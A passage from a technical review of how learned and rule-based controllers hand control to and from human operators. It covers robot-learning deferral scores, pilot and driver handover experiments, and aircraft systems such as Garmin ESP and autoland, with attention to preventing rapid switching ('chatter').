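AutoIntervene, the two-armed system with a persistence count in each direction, computes its deferral score by comparing the robot's planned movements with recordings of successful runs. According to Tang and Zhi, it uses the robot's camera images to find similar moments in those recordings, then checks whether the planned movements resemble what happened next. The system searches only the current phase of the task and what follows it while the robot is in control, but searches the whole recording while the operator is in control, because the operator may have completed or undone a step.

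The two searches give different ranges of scores, so each direction needs its own threshold. The team sets both by running the checks on successful demonstrations held out from training and choosing levels that these runs rarely violate. The system sets the thresholds again after each round of learning. This avoids manual tuning but doesn't ensure that the return test is stricter. The system limits chatter mainly by using persistence counts and averaging the recent scores for planned movements.

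Tang and Zhi report higher success after learning and less operator time on real tasks, including handling towels and fabric bags, than when people decided for themselves when to intervene. Operator time is only part of a supervisor's burden, though.

A plain hysteresis band is easier to set when the score is a direct measurement. In *Extreme Motion Generation via Hybrid Null-Space Control for Straight-Line Path Following* (2026), a learned controller moves a robot arm until a joint is 98% of the way from the middle of its range to its limit. A conventional controller then takes over and gives control back once this falls below 94%. The gap is meant to reduce chattering. Four percentage points can be enough for a joint angle, which sensors measure accurately, but would be a very narrow band for a learned estimate of risk. No human takes part, so either controller can start at once.

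### Calls that turn out to be unnecessary

The robot that calls on GPT-6 Astra for help does so too often, which is the opposite of LazyDAgger's error. It runs π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Sun and colleagues tested the robot on 200 simulated episodes. It called for help in 61, and in 48 of those Astra assessed the situation and gave control straight back without moving the robot. The 139 episodes without a call all succeeded, so the robot never failed to call when it needed help.

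The persistence rule and the pause between calls did not prevent these unnecessary calls. Across all tasks, π0.5 succeeded alone in 78% of trials restarted from the point of the first call. Help raised the total number of successes only slightly, from 191 to 195.

An unnecessary call to a language model takes some computing time. The robot's average speed across all episodes fell from about eight steps a second to fewer than three, though mostly because of the episodes in which Astra did take over. If the helper had been a person, each of those 48 episodes would have interrupted them needlessly, and they would have had to look at the scene and hand control back. After enough of these interruptions, the person might stop looking carefully.

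### Tasks that can wait

As with the cloth, a delay before the helper takes over does no harm in the ring-and-peg task, because the simulation stops until the person presses a key. This makes frequent switching look safer than it would be on an aircraft. SafeDAgger's 17 successes in the ring test depended on 81 interventions, and the simulated robot stood still at the start of every one. Several of the failure detectors that Tang and Zhi review also rely on waiting. One pauses the robot until a disturbance has passed, and another sends it back to an earlier safe position.

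Waiting doesn't help if the handover itself upsets the task. In *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), a robot hand held a power drill or a bread clip while control switched between a learned policy and a human operator, whose hand movements guided the robot's fingers. The operator took control three times in each trial. When the robot's fingers jumped to match the operator's hand, the robot often dropped the tool or released the drill's trigger. The jump was larger with the bread clip, which the hand holds in a more open position, but even the smaller jump with the drill was enough to disturb the trigger.

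The paper uses a relative mapping from the operator's hand to the robot's to avoid the sudden jump. In 30 trials with each object, the robot kept its grasp nearly every time. The only failure with the bread clip came from a movement the operator made after a successful handover. AutoIntervene avoids the same problem mechanically. The operator steers by moving a second pair of arms. While the robot's policy is in control, these arms follow the same commands as the working pair, so they are already in the right position when the operator takes hold.

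Both designs make each handover gentler but no less frequent, so they are a useful addition to a hysteresis band or a dwell timer. They account for the position of the operator's hands but not for what the operator knows about the task at that moment.

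## Experiments with people: pilots, drivers and robot operators

The cloth and the pegs could wait while a supervisor got ready, but an aircraft or a car keeps moving, so experiments with pilots and drivers have to measure what happens to the task in the seconds around a handover. Many of them study *adaptive automation*, in which a computer takes over part of a busy person's work and later gives it back. This is the reverse of deferral, because the computer steps in when the person is struggling. But every cycle includes a return to manual control, which deferral also requires.

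### Do short cycles harm performance?

An early experiment found no harm, but its cycles were short only compared with a whole flight. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) gave 24 non-pilots three tasks on a simulated cockpit display. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting symbol centred in a window, watched four engine gauges for malfunctions, and ran pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level.

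In each half-hour session, participants did every task by hand for the first ten minutes. A program then took over one of the tasks for ten minutes, though participants still had to supervise it. For the last ten minutes they did everything by hand again. Each participant completed four sessions, and the average results were as follows.

| | Manual, first ten minutes | Manual, last ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
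| Tracking error | 135.4 | 127.9 |
| Time to respond to a malfunction | 3.79 s | 3.47 s |
| Malfunctions caught | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| Fuel error, in gallons | 464 | 443 |

None of these differences was statistically reliable, and three of the four favour the period after the return. But that period always came later in the session, so practice could have hidden a cost. (One group of six never used the automation and did an unrelated task in the middle ten minutes. A comparison with that group could have tested for this, but the team saw no cost to explain and didn't make it.)

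A ten-minute average also hides brief effects. If tracking error doubled for the first 20 seconds after each return to manual control, the average would rise by only about 3%. The experiment also has little to do with chatter, because these returns happened only once every half hour.

Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, shortened the cycle to seconds because they were worried about something much like chatter. A system might take over a task when the pilot's workload crosses a threshold, and be so capable that it settles the situation almost at once and hands the task back. The effort of resuming the task would then push the workload over the threshold again, and the automation would take over again. They warned that this oscillation could become uncontrollable, and that pilots might find brief spells of automation so distracting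 that they would turn the system off. The oscillation resembles the noise-free cycle described earlier, except that here the effort of the handover changes the score.

Six pilots took part, with an average of 3,708 flying hours. They had much the same three tasks as the earlier participants, and the tracking task alternated between the pilot and the automation every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Each cycle length had three levels of difficulty, making nine five-minute conditions. The display changed at every handover to show whether the pilot or the automation had control.

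The pilots tracked better with 15-second cycles than with 60-second cycles, but their fuel management and monitoring did not differ with cycle length. Scallen and colleagues had expected better tracking with the longer cycles, so they looked separately at the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control. In that period, pilots tracked equally well whether they had just rested from tracking for 15 seconds or for a minute.

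The extra error with long cycles must therefore have built up later in the manual spells. These lasted as long as the automated ones, so a pilot on 60-second cycles also had to track for 60 seconds at a stretch. It appears that error rose because the pilot tracked for longer without a break, and that the length of the preceding automated spell made no difference.

This comparison can't rule out that every handover worsens tracking by the same amount, because all nine conditions alternated and there was no uninterrupted tracking to compare them with. If every return brought two seconds of poor tracking, the first 15 seconds would be equally affected in every condition. But those two seconds would be a much larger share of a 15-second spell than of a 60-second spell, and tracking was still better overall in the 15-second spells. Any such effect must have been smaller than the benefit of tracking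 in short spells.

Scallen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "excessively short cycles of automation prove disruptive to performance". Their discussion contains three pieces of support for this, none of them a measurement of performance:

- The pilots rated time pressure and mental effort higher with 15-second cycles. The discussion treats these differences as significant, but both just missed the usual standard (p = 0.06 and p = 0.08, where 0.05 is the limit).
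- Five of the six pilots answered a questionnaire afterwards in full, and they called the changes moderately distracting. Three said that they could not track at their best immediately after a return, though two of these said that it took only a short time. The pilots were only moderately able to tell the three cycle lengths apart.
- In a preliminary study, pilots had said that very short cycles made it hard to regain control. Scallen and colleagues acknowledge that their new data did not support this.

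A fairer reading is that the pilots tracked better with short cycles and may have worked harder to do so. That possible extra effort is still a concern, because pilots who can keep it up for five minutes might not manage it for an hour. The experiment offers no evidence that switching every 15 seconds made them fly worse, but with only six pilots it also offers little evidence that switching was harmless.

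Scallen and colleagues recommend a dwell time, which they call a moratorium. But their results can't help a designer choose its length, because the shortest cycle they tried gave the best tracking.

### Who should start the handover?

In these experiments, a timer switched the task between person and machine, and the participants had no control over the handovers. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) examined whether it matters who decides on a handover. In their study for the US Army, 24 Army aviators worked at a simulated cockpit with four simultaneous tasks: tracking, fuel management, warning lights and radio calls.

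A program estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks on the screen and applied a hysteresis band to the estimate. It selected a task for the automation to take over when workload was above an upper threshold, and selected one to give back when workload was below a lower threshold.

With *forced* handovers, the system moved the task automatically, and the aviator could neither refuse nor start a handover. With *voluntary* handovers, a switch on the screen changed colour to suggest a handover, and the aviator decided whether to make it. The team tried both methods with and without a panel that showed the workload estimate and the thresholds. Each aviator spent ten minutes on each of the four combinations.

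During each run the team froze the simulation and asked questions at three levels. *Perception* questions were about the current display, such as which warning lights were on. *Comprehension* questions were about the wider situation, such as which tasks the automation had controlled in the last round. *Projection* questions were about what would happen next. A perfect score is 1.

| | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, with panel | Voluntary, with panel |
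|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Voluntary handovers raised comprehension a good deal. This is the study's most useful result on mode confusion, because at least one of the comprehension questions asked who had been in control. The gain is partly a result of the method, though, since people who press a switch themselves are likely to remember which task they handed over. Perception was somewhat lower with voluntary handovers, perhaps because considering each suggestion took attention away from the display.

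On a questionnaire, the aviators rated their trust in the automation about the same under both methods. But when the automation was managing the fuel, they spent less time looking at that task if the handovers were voluntary (12% against 18% without the panel, and 14% against 33% with it). Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as more trust. It could also be a warning sign, because someone who has hardly looked at a task is less ready to take it back.

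The handover method had no reliable effect on overall workload. The aviators scored much higher on the radio task with voluntary handovers, at 62 and 77 points compared with 48 and 41. The automation scored about 80 on that task, so the aviators may have done better partly by choosing to leave the radio to it.

Vogl and colleagues advise against the extra panel, writing that it increased workload, made multitasking less efficient and weakened projection. Their table of averages appears to contradict this. Projection was higher with the panel, as shown above, and so was the measure of multitasking efficiency, at 0.76 and 0.83 compared with 0.62 and 0.64 without it. The aviators' average workload ratings were between 60 and 62 on a scale of 0 to 100 in all four conditions. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the result for voluntary handovers is safer to use.

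Drivers also seem to benefit from choosing when to take over. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took over from an automated car. Those who did so at their own pace steered less erratically for the first 20 seconds than those who took over when the car required it.

A voluntary handover also lets the pilot ignore most of a burst of requests from a deferring controller. The requests would still interrupt the pilot, and they could chatter even if control did not. The controller must also keep flying acceptably until the pilot agrees. If it cannot, the handover has to be forced.

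### When operator and robot can both switch

Some systems let either the human or the machine start a handover. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes one built for a small wheeled robot of the kind that might search a damaged building. A remote operator either drives the robot with a joypad or lets it navigate by itself, and can press a button to switch between the two. A program can also switch if progress is poor.

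To judge progress, the program compares the robot's speed with the speed that an ideal planner would choose on the way to the goal. The shortfall e is noisy, so the program keeps a running average E:

E[now] = 0.06·e[now] + 0.94·E[before]

The first version switched control whenever the smoothed score E exceeded 0.07 metres per second, regardless of who was driving. Chiou and colleagues tried it on a small number of people, but it switched so often that they called it "intrusive and impractical" and abandoned it.

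The researchers had chosen the two numbers by replaying recordings of earlier trials, in which only the operators could switch. They searched for the values that best reproduced the operators' choices, with a penalty for every extra switch. But in a recording, a switch that the program proposes doesn't affect what the robot does next, so replays can't reveal a cycle in which each handover helps to cause the next.

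The design made such a cycle likely. A stalled robot needs time to pick up speed after a handover, and E still reflects the previous driver's poor progress. E can therefore exceed the threshold before the new driver has had time to bring it down. Chiou and colleagues describe no pause or reset after a switch that would prevent this.

Their second version uses fuzzy logic, which replaces a sharp limit with overlapping categories such as "medium" and "large". It switches control when the shortfall is large, unless the robot is reversing, since a reversing driver is probably already trying to get out of trouble. According to the published curves, control of a robot moving forward switches at about 0.074 metres per second, hardly above the old limit. If this version chattered less, the exception for reversing is probably a large part of the reason.

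The team tested the second version in two experiments. In the first, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. False sensor readings disrupted the robot's navigation on two stretches, and on two others the operator had to solve puzzles while the robot was moving. In the second, 12 people used a real robot to search real offices for toy animals that stood for victims. The workload ratings run from 0 to 100.

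| Who could switch | Switches per trial | Of these, by the program | Time to finish | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simulated robot* | | | | |
| Operator | 10.4 | – | 419 s | 44 |
| Operator and program | 13.6 | 1.3 | 374 s | 33 |
| Program | 3.1 | 3.1 | 392 s | 29 |
| *Real robot* | | | | |
| Operator | 9.1 | – | 328 s | 26 |
| Operator and program | 15.1 | 3.4 | 350 s | 30 |
| Nobody (operator drives) | – | – | 366 s | 39 |

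With the simulated robot, the program alone switched less than a third as often as the operators did and still finished sooner. This comparison favours the program, because the operator-only trials took place seven months earlier and the same people had practised since then. The number of times an operator switched was unrelated to how well the trial went. It was largely a personal habit, since people who switched often when only they could switch also did so when they shared control with the program (correlation 0.85). Some handovers therefore serve no purpose even when a person starts them, although at about two a minute they are far too infrequent to count as chatter.

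With the real robot, operators and the program came into conflict over control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and others edged slowly through a gap beside a box that was missing from the robot's map. In both cases the robot moved more slowly than the ideal planner would have, so the program took control from operators who were acting sensibly.

Operators seem to have usually reversed the program's switches. If they had reversed every one, the program's 3.4 switches per trial would have added 6.8 switches in total, and the actual increase was 6.0. Trials in which the program switched more often also took longer. The interference may have slowed people down, or people who were already slow may have set off the program more often.

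A hysteresis band would not settle this kind of dispute, because adding a second threshold on the same score doesn't resolve a disagreement between the program and the operator about what the robot should be doing. An operator who takes control back shows that the program's estimate is wrong in that situation. One sensible response would be a latch that lets the program suggest a change, but not make one, after an operator has reversed its decision.

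### How long recovery takes

A dwell time should be long enough for the person to do something useful before losing control again. The figure designers most often have is the *takeover time*, the time from an alert until the driver first steers, brakes or switches off the automation. In 2019 Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average of just under three seconds. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and later when they were holding a phone or another device.

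*Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) compared two triggers for handing a simulated car back to its driver. The automation switched itself off either at regular intervals or when the driver had been looking away from the road for too long. From about ten seconds after the handover, drivers steered more steadily if it had come at a regular interval. In both conditions, they needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize the car's position in its lane.

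The gaze-based condition more closely resembles handover by a deferral score, because drivers couldn't predict when the car would hand over control. The car also handed over precisely when they were not watching the road. A system whose deferral score ignores the pilot's attention could accidentally do the same.

In an experiment by Desmond and colleagues, which Bhardwaj and colleagues describe, some drivers had to correct the car's course after its automation failed, and others had to correct for a gust of wind while already driving by hand. The drivers who had just taken over did worse for the first 20 seconds.

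Recovery is harder still if the vehicle no longer responds as it did when the person last had control. In *Motor Learning Affects Car-to-Driver Handover in Automated Vehicles* (2016), Russell, Harbott and colleagues tested 22 drivers on a track. When the steering had changed since they last drove, drivers steered differently through a lane change after the handover and needed time to adjust. A learned controller is most likely to defer to the pilot in unusual conditions, such as strong gusts or ice on the wings, and the aircraft may then respond differently than it did when the pilot last flew it.

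These figures imply very different dwell times. A designer using the average takeover time might let the machine take control back after three or four seconds, when the driver has barely begun to steer. The 5.13 seconds between switches that the Delft team calculated for its model driver would also be too short for a driver like those in the simulator. A driver who needs 35 seconds to become steady will not settle within a ten-second spell, and a spell must last 70 seconds for half of it to be steady driving. An approach of three or four minutes has room for perhaps two such spells, which is close to an episode-level handover.

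The pilots on 15-second cycles tracked well in periods far shorter than 35 seconds, which seems to contradict this. But they had been away from the task for at most a minute, the handovers came at regular times, and a simple tracking task has no traffic or road layout to remember. The drivers had more time to lose track of the situation. How much a handover impairs performance therefore probably depends on how long the person has been out of control and what has changed in the meantime.

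The cost models described earlier assign the same penalty to every switch. If a short absence makes the next return easier, a fixed penalty overstates the difficulty of returning control to a pilot who was flying ten seconds ago. That pilot still has to find out whether anything has changed, and a designer can't assume that this takes no time. Measuring the right penalty would require an experiment that varies the lengths of the automated and manual spells separately, which Scallen and colleagues did not do.

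### Sharing the controls instead

*Haptic shared control* avoids handovers by having a person and a machine operate the same control at the same time. In a car, a motor turns the steering wheel as the automation commands, with about the strength of a human driver. The driver feels this and can overrule it by gripping harder, or relax and let the wheel turn. Authority shifts gradually with the tension in the driver's arms, so there is no threshold at which it switches between driver and machine.

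Bhardwaj and colleagues compared this with two designs in which control passes all at once between driver and automation. In their *autopilot* design, the driver pressed a button to take over from the automation. In their *active safety* design, the automation took over when it expected a collision.

Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at a constant 10 metres per second along a winding road with ten obstacles. Drivers could see an obstacle from 40 metres away, which gave them four seconds to avoid it. In each run, two randomly chosen obstacles were invisible to the driver, and the automation could not detect two others. Each person drove each design three times, so each design was tested on 66 obstacles that only the automation could detect and 66 that only the driver could see.

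Haptic shared control gave the best overall performance. The autopilot design did worst with obstacles that the automation had missed, and the active safety design did worst with those that the driver could not see. In both cases, the side that was steering had not detected the obstacle, and the other side had to take over within four seconds. The pattern fits the idea that a sudden transfer is itself a weak point, because either the driver or the automation could detect each obstacle in time.

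Shared control also had a drawback compared with a driver or the automation alone, because teams sometimes hit obstacles that both partners could detect. The obstacles stood on the centre line, so passing on either side was reasonable. If the driver pulls left while the motor pulls right, the car may go straight ahead. To reduce such conflicts, the automation planned a new path every 0.3 seconds, taking the current steering angle into account each time.

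The experiment is clearly limited as evidence about repeated deferral. The drivers knew in advance that they and the automation would each miss some obstacles, and 40% of the obstacles involved such a fault, far more than on a real road. The simulator was simple and the speed was constant. Each run lasted 90 seconds, and the main measure was how often the vehicle hit something, not how often control switched between driver and automation. None of the designs used a deferral score.

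Haptic sharing also requires a person to stay at the wheel. A driver can't read for ten minutes while using it, and it would not have helped the people in the ThriftyDAgger study who played cards while supervising three robots. A system that calls on a person who is doing something else still has to hand over control.

Blending would not automatically remove the effects of a noisy score, because chatter between two controllers could become rapid variation in the strength of one. Some systems set the machine's share of control by a formula, and a designer might base that formula on the deferral score. Suppose that on the invented approach the learned controller has full authority at a score of 0.50 and none at 0.70, with its share falling evenly in between. At 1.6 seconds the score is 0.63 and the controller's share is 35%. Two tenths of a second later the score is 0.56 and the share is 70%.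 The force the pilot feels on the stick has doubled for no reason the pilot can see, although nobody has lost control of the aircraft. The Michigan design avoids this because the motor's stiffness doesn't depend on a score.

### Switching every second

None of the experiments described here tested people with irregular handovers, about a second apart, caused by a learned score repeatedly crossing a threshold. In the fastest regular cycle, pilots had 15 seconds between handovers. The operators of the real robot had a handover about every 23 seconds on average, and they started most of them themselves. The invented approach had one every quarter of a second, about sixty times the pilots' rate.

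It is unsafe to extrapolate across such a gap in either direction. The pilots' good results with short cycles don't imply that even shorter ones would be better, because at some point a spell ends before the pilot can react. A designer also can't assume that a pilot who loses control for half a second needs the 35 seconds from the driving simulator to recover, because the pilot may never let go of the controls during such a brief interruption. The main danger might then be that the pilot's correction has no effect because the machine has control at that instant, or that the pilot and the machine both make the same correction.

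A direct test would be fairly simple to run in a flight simulator. Experimenters would first record the gusts and the noise in a real controller's deferral score. Each pilot would then fly through the same gusts in separate runs with a single threshold, a hysteresis band and a dwell time. The score would have to respond to the pilot's flying, because a fixed recording would miss any cycle that the handovers cause. The experimenters would measure the flight path in the first seconds after each handover, and would sometimes freeze the simulator and ask the pilot who was flying.

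The closest thing to such a test is Chiou and colleagues' trial of their single threshold, which had human operators, an automatic score and far too many handovers. The team quickly saw that it did not work and moved on, which was reasonable for people building a robot, but they published neither a count of the switches nor a measure of their effect on the operators.

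## Systems in service: how aircraft use thresholds, timers and latches

Makers of aircraft equipment built bands, timers and latches into their systems without waiting for an experiment on handovers a second apart. Pilot's guides and test reports give many of the settings.

Some of these systems move the controls, so they change who has authority. Others only give advice while the pilot does all the flying, but advice that reverses every two seconds is still hard to follow. The systems described below use rules based on measured quantities, such as bank angle or the distance to another aircraft. None has a learned controller that defers according to its own confidence.

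### A corrective force with two thresholds

Garmin's Electronic Stability and Protection (ESP) pushes on the controls of a small aircraft when the aircraft banks or pitches too far. As in adaptive automation, the machine intervenes while the human is flying, and the designer has to prevent chatter. According to Garmin's guide to the G2000 flight displays of the Cessna T240, ESP shares the autopilot's sensors and servos (the motors that move the controls) but works only when the autopilot is off and the aircraft is more than 200 feet above the ground.

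The force comes on when the bank angle exceeds 45° and goes off when the angle has fallen to 30°. If turbulence rocked the aircraft between 42° and 48°, a single threshold at 45° would make the servos engage and release on every swing, but with the lower release threshold they stay engaged until the bank angle falls to 30°.

A hysteresis band can confuse a pilot because it makes the system's response depend on what happened earlier. At a bank angle of 40°, for example, the force may be on or off. Garmin shows the pilot which threshold applies by moving a mark on the bank scale. The mark is at 45° while the force is off and moves to 30° when the force comes on.

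The display doesn't mark where ESP's force starts or stops in pitch. According to Garmin's guide for the Beechcraft 300, an engaged ESP resists the pilot between 15° and 50° nose-up and between 12° and 50° nose-down. For excessive speed, the guide mentions only one limit, the maximum operating speed. ESP raises the nose when the aircraft exceeds that limit and stops when the speed is back within it.

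The pilot keeps a good deal of authority throughout. Garmin's *GFC 600 Pilot's Guide* (2021) calls ESP a "soft barrier" that the pilot can easily overpower. A journalist for AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, tried it in flight and estimated the force at 10 pounds at 45° of bank. ESP eased the aircraft back to 30° and pushed harder when the journalist steepened the bank to 60°. ESP resembles the haptic shared control in the driving simulator more than a complete handover.

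A pilot who wants a steep turn can also hold down the autopilot disconnect switch. The force returns on release if the bank is still within ESP's range, so the pilot's override lasts only as long as the switch is down. (Repeated re-engagement can be dangerous when the system is wrong, as the accidents involving Boeing's MCAS software showed.)

ESP switches itself off at 75° of bank. The force Garmin describes grows with the bank angle, so it is probably near its strongest just before it disappears. The autopilot can't take over either, because 75° is also the limit for engaging it. For a few seconds, the automation therefore defers to a pilot who has sole control of an aircraft nearly on its side and is most in need of help.

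### From a push to the autopilot

A pilot who is disoriented in cloud may keep resisting the force. If ESP has been engaged for a total of more than ten seconds in a 20-second interval, the autopilot comes on in *level mode*, which brings the aircraft to zero bank and zero climb, and a voice announces "Engaging Autopilot".

A hypothetical example shows how the two rules combine. A pilot looking down at a chart notices that the aircraft is banking, corrects it and looks down again.

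| Time | Bank angle | Corrective force | Time engaged so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40°, increasing | off | 0 s |
| 1 s | passes 45° | on | 0 s |
| 3 s | back down to 45° | on | 2 s |
| 4 s | 40°, decreasing | on | 3 s |
| 7 s | reaches 30° | off | 6 s |
| 10 s | 40°, increasing | off | 6 s |
| 12 s | passes 45° | on | 6 s |
| 16 s | 50° | on | 10 s |

Just after 16 seconds the total exceeds ten, and the autopilot levels the wings. An ordinary persistence timer requiring ten consecutive seconds would have reset at 7 seconds. It would not have engaged the autopilot until 22 seconds, and then only if the pilot had not already recovered.

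The autopilot stays in level mode until the pilot selects another mode, according to Garmin, whereas ESP disengages when the bank falls below 30°. This latch hands the autopilot the whole recovery instead of a few seconds of it. ESP can therefore engage and disengage freely at first, because the pilot can resist each push, but if the pilot keeps needing it, the autopilot takes control until the pilot deliberately takes it back.

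The counting rule stops only some cycles. If the pilot repeatedly applies force for four seconds and releases it for six, the force is on for eight seconds in every 20. The autopilot never engages, and the cycle can continue for the rest of the flight.

The band also affects some pilots who are flying well. Suppose a pilot practising steep turns overshoots to 46° and then settles at 40°. ESP stays engaged because the bank has not fallen to 30°, and ten seconds later the autopilot ends the turn. ESP would not have engaged if the pilot had rolled straight to 40° without passing 45°.

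This follows from the guide's chapter on ESP, but the chapter on the autopilot describes the trigger differently, as flight beyond the normal thresholds for more than half of the last 20 seconds. If that means time spent above 45°, level mode would not engage for the pilot at 40°. In the invented excursion, the total at 16 seconds would be six seconds instead of ten, and level mode would engage four seconds later if the bank stayed above 45°. A pilot can't tell from the guide which version the software follows.

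The manual is weak evidence in other ways too. It gives the angles but not the reasons for choosing them, and it doesn't report how often ESP engages, how often it does so against a competent pilot, or how many engagements the 15° gap prevents. The journalist's flight confirms that the force releases at 30°, but it was a demonstration with Garmin's chief test pilot in the next seat.

### An emergency landing that the pilot can cancel

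Level mode only keeps an aircraft upright, whereas Garmin's emergency autoland can land it. According to AOPA's *hands off*, in aircraft that have both, autoland starts if the pilot still hasn't turned level mode off after a further period. In the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the system first stabilizes the aircraft and tests whether the pilot responds, then takes over only if there is no input. It makes the same check after an automatic emergency descent. The pilot or a passenger can also start autoland by pressing a button.

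A pilot may also collapse while the autopilot is following the planned route perfectly, so that neither ESP nor a descent gives any sign of trouble. King Air Magazine (2023) describes a chain of timers for this case:

- If nobody has touched a Garmin control for 20 minutes, a message appears on a display.
- After another minute without a response, the message turns amber and a chime sounds.
- After a further 30 seconds, the message turns red, the chime sounds again, and the autoland sequence begins.

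These persistence timers add up to 21.5 minutes, during which an aircraft at 250 knots covers about 90 nautical miles. This delay is tolerable because the autopilot is already flying and the danger grows slowly. Even a one-minute timer would be too long for a steep bank.

A delay after activation gives one more chance to stop the system. The British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (2024), gives this delay as up to ten seconds when someone has pressed the button and two minutes when the system has started by itself. The difference is sensible, since pressing a clearly marked button is better evidence of an emergency than a long silence. The two minutes may overlap with the magazine's final warnings.

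The pilot can take control back at any time by pressing the red disconnect button on the yoke or the autopilot button on the panel. Autoland takes minutes and several unanswered prompts to engage automatically but only one press to disengage, because the law and the designers both treat a responsive pilot as the proper person to fly. Runtime assurance has the opposite arrangement because its trusted party is the backup.

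Pressing the button is therefore the only test of whether the pilot is fit to fly. A pilot short of oxygen might still manage to press it, and a loss of cabin pressure can lead to autoland. Stricter conditions for returning control would guard against this, but they would also lock out a healthy pilot after a false activation.

The service record is too short to show whether the timers are set well. Three types of aircraft were certified with autoland in 2020. The Civil Aviation Authority wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet used it for an incapacitated pilot outside the manufacturer's testing. Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system* reports that a Beechcraft King Air landed under autoland control in Colorado on 20 December 2025, which Garmin called the first start-to-finish use. That landing is evidence that the latch can hold all the way to the runway. To set the timers well, a designer would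 also need to know how often healthy pilots have had to cancel autoland.

### Filtering alerts: M of N

A pilot flying an uncrewed aircraft from the ground can't look out of a window for other traffic, so *detect-and-avoid* software detects it instead. NASA publishes a reference version called DAIDALUS, which gives three levels of alert: preventive, corrective and warning. It also marks the headings, speeds and altitudes that would bring the aircraft too close to another one. The alerts and markings are advice, so a flickering alert does not transfer control, but it can lead the pilot to start a turn and then abandon it.

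The core of DAIDALUS calculates each result from the aircraft's current positions and velocities and stores no earlier results, so an aircraft near a boundary could set the alert off and clear it again every second. Optional hysteresis and persistence logic is meant to prevent this by keeping a history. Each second, the program that runs DAIDALUS should supply all the traffic data before requesting any results, because mixing the two steps can erase that history. The alerts would still be valid for the current moment, but they would no longer be protected against flicker, even though the settings file would still list the protection as enabled.

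Another filter is an *M-of-N* rule, which turns an alert on when at least M of the last N readings meet the alert condition. One DAIDALUS setting uses a two-of-four rule with a persistence of four seconds. In the invented sequence below, the software takes one reading a second, and readings 2, 6 and 8 indicate a conflict.

| Rule | Readings at which the alert is on |
|---|---|
| Each reading by itself | 2, 6, 8 |
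| Two in a row | none |
| Two of the last four | 8, 9 |
| Two of the last four, then at least four seconds | 8 to 12 |

At reading 6 the last four readings contain only one conflict, because reading 2 has dropped out of the window. At reading 8 they contain two, so the alert comes on. By reading 10 only one is left, so without the four-second minimum the alert would end after two seconds.

The two-of-four rule tolerates a missed reading during a real conflict, but a rule requiring two detections in a row does not. Consider a sensor that detects a real conflict in 70% of its readings and reports a false one in 10% of readings when there is none, with independent errors. The two-of-four rule would keep the alert on 92% of the time during a real conflict and 5% of the time otherwise. The two-in-a-row rule would keep it on 49% and 1% of the time, respectively. Garmin's rule of ten seconds in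 20 has the same form as the two-of-four rule, as does the rule of four scores in five for the robot that called on GPT-6 Astra.

### What a four-second minimum did in flight

In 2016 NASA flew an uncrewed aircraft against real traffic with another detect-and-avoid program, JADEM. *Flight Test 4 JADEM Preliminary Results* (Isaacson, Gong and colleagues, 2016) explains that under the draft requirements for such systems, an alert had to last at least four seconds before it could be downgraded or cleared, but a more serious alert could replace it immediately.

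In the 25-second worked example, the alert level that the software calculates changes seven times, but the level the pilot sees changes five times. The minimum alert duration therefore removes some of the flicker. It does not delay warnings, so one preventive alert lasts only a second before a warning replaces it.

In one flight log, the alerts kept switching even though each level lasted at least five seconds, as the rule requires. The aircraft gave a preventive alert at 15:07:25, a corrective one at 15:07:30, another preventive one at 15:07:35 and another corrective one at 15:07:42. In 17 seconds, the advice changed from monitoring the other aircraft to avoiding it, back to monitoring, and back to avoiding. A 12-second minimum would have joined the two corrective alerts into one, but it would also have kept outdated alerts on the screen longer in all other encounters.

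The advice on which way to turn was less stable. If the aircraft was already about to come too close to another, JADEM recommended a left or right turn to regain distance. The recommendation often swapped sides when the other aircraft did not broadcast its satellite position, because the software then had to rely on less accurate measurements. JADEM's calculation included a penalty for changing the manoeuvre, but it was probably too small for such noisy measurements. Isaacson and colleagues recommended choosing one direction and keeping it unless there is overwhelming evidence against it.

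More than half of these turn recommendations came less than ten seconds before the separate collision avoidance system issued an instruction to climb or descend. A pilot who had just begun a turn then had to respond to a different instruction. A minimum time within one system can't prevent this, because the second system has its own thresholds and can issue an instruction before that time ends.

JADEM also kept the more cautious range of marked headings on display for a set time, which stopped the edges of the range from jumping between, say, 30° and 50°. As a result, the display could indicate a 15° turn when 5° would have been enough.

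### Charging for reversed advice

TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large airliners carry, tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft is dangerously close, and it can reverse its instruction if the first one no longer works. Its designers wrote its rules by hand, but ACAS X, developed to replace it, gets its instructions from a table that a computer calculates in advance by solving a Markov decision process. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the system estimates where the aircraft are each second and looks up the penalty for every possible action.

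*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the team set those costs. The team assigned a cost to a near collision, to starting an alert, to strengthening it (for example, from a climb of 1,500 feet per minute to one of 2,500) and to reversing it. Ending an alert earns a small reward. These are switching costs as described earlier, but they apply to advice.

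The first version of the table reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The computer had found the optimal policy for the penalties and model it was given, so even an optimal policy can chatter when the penalty for switching is too low.

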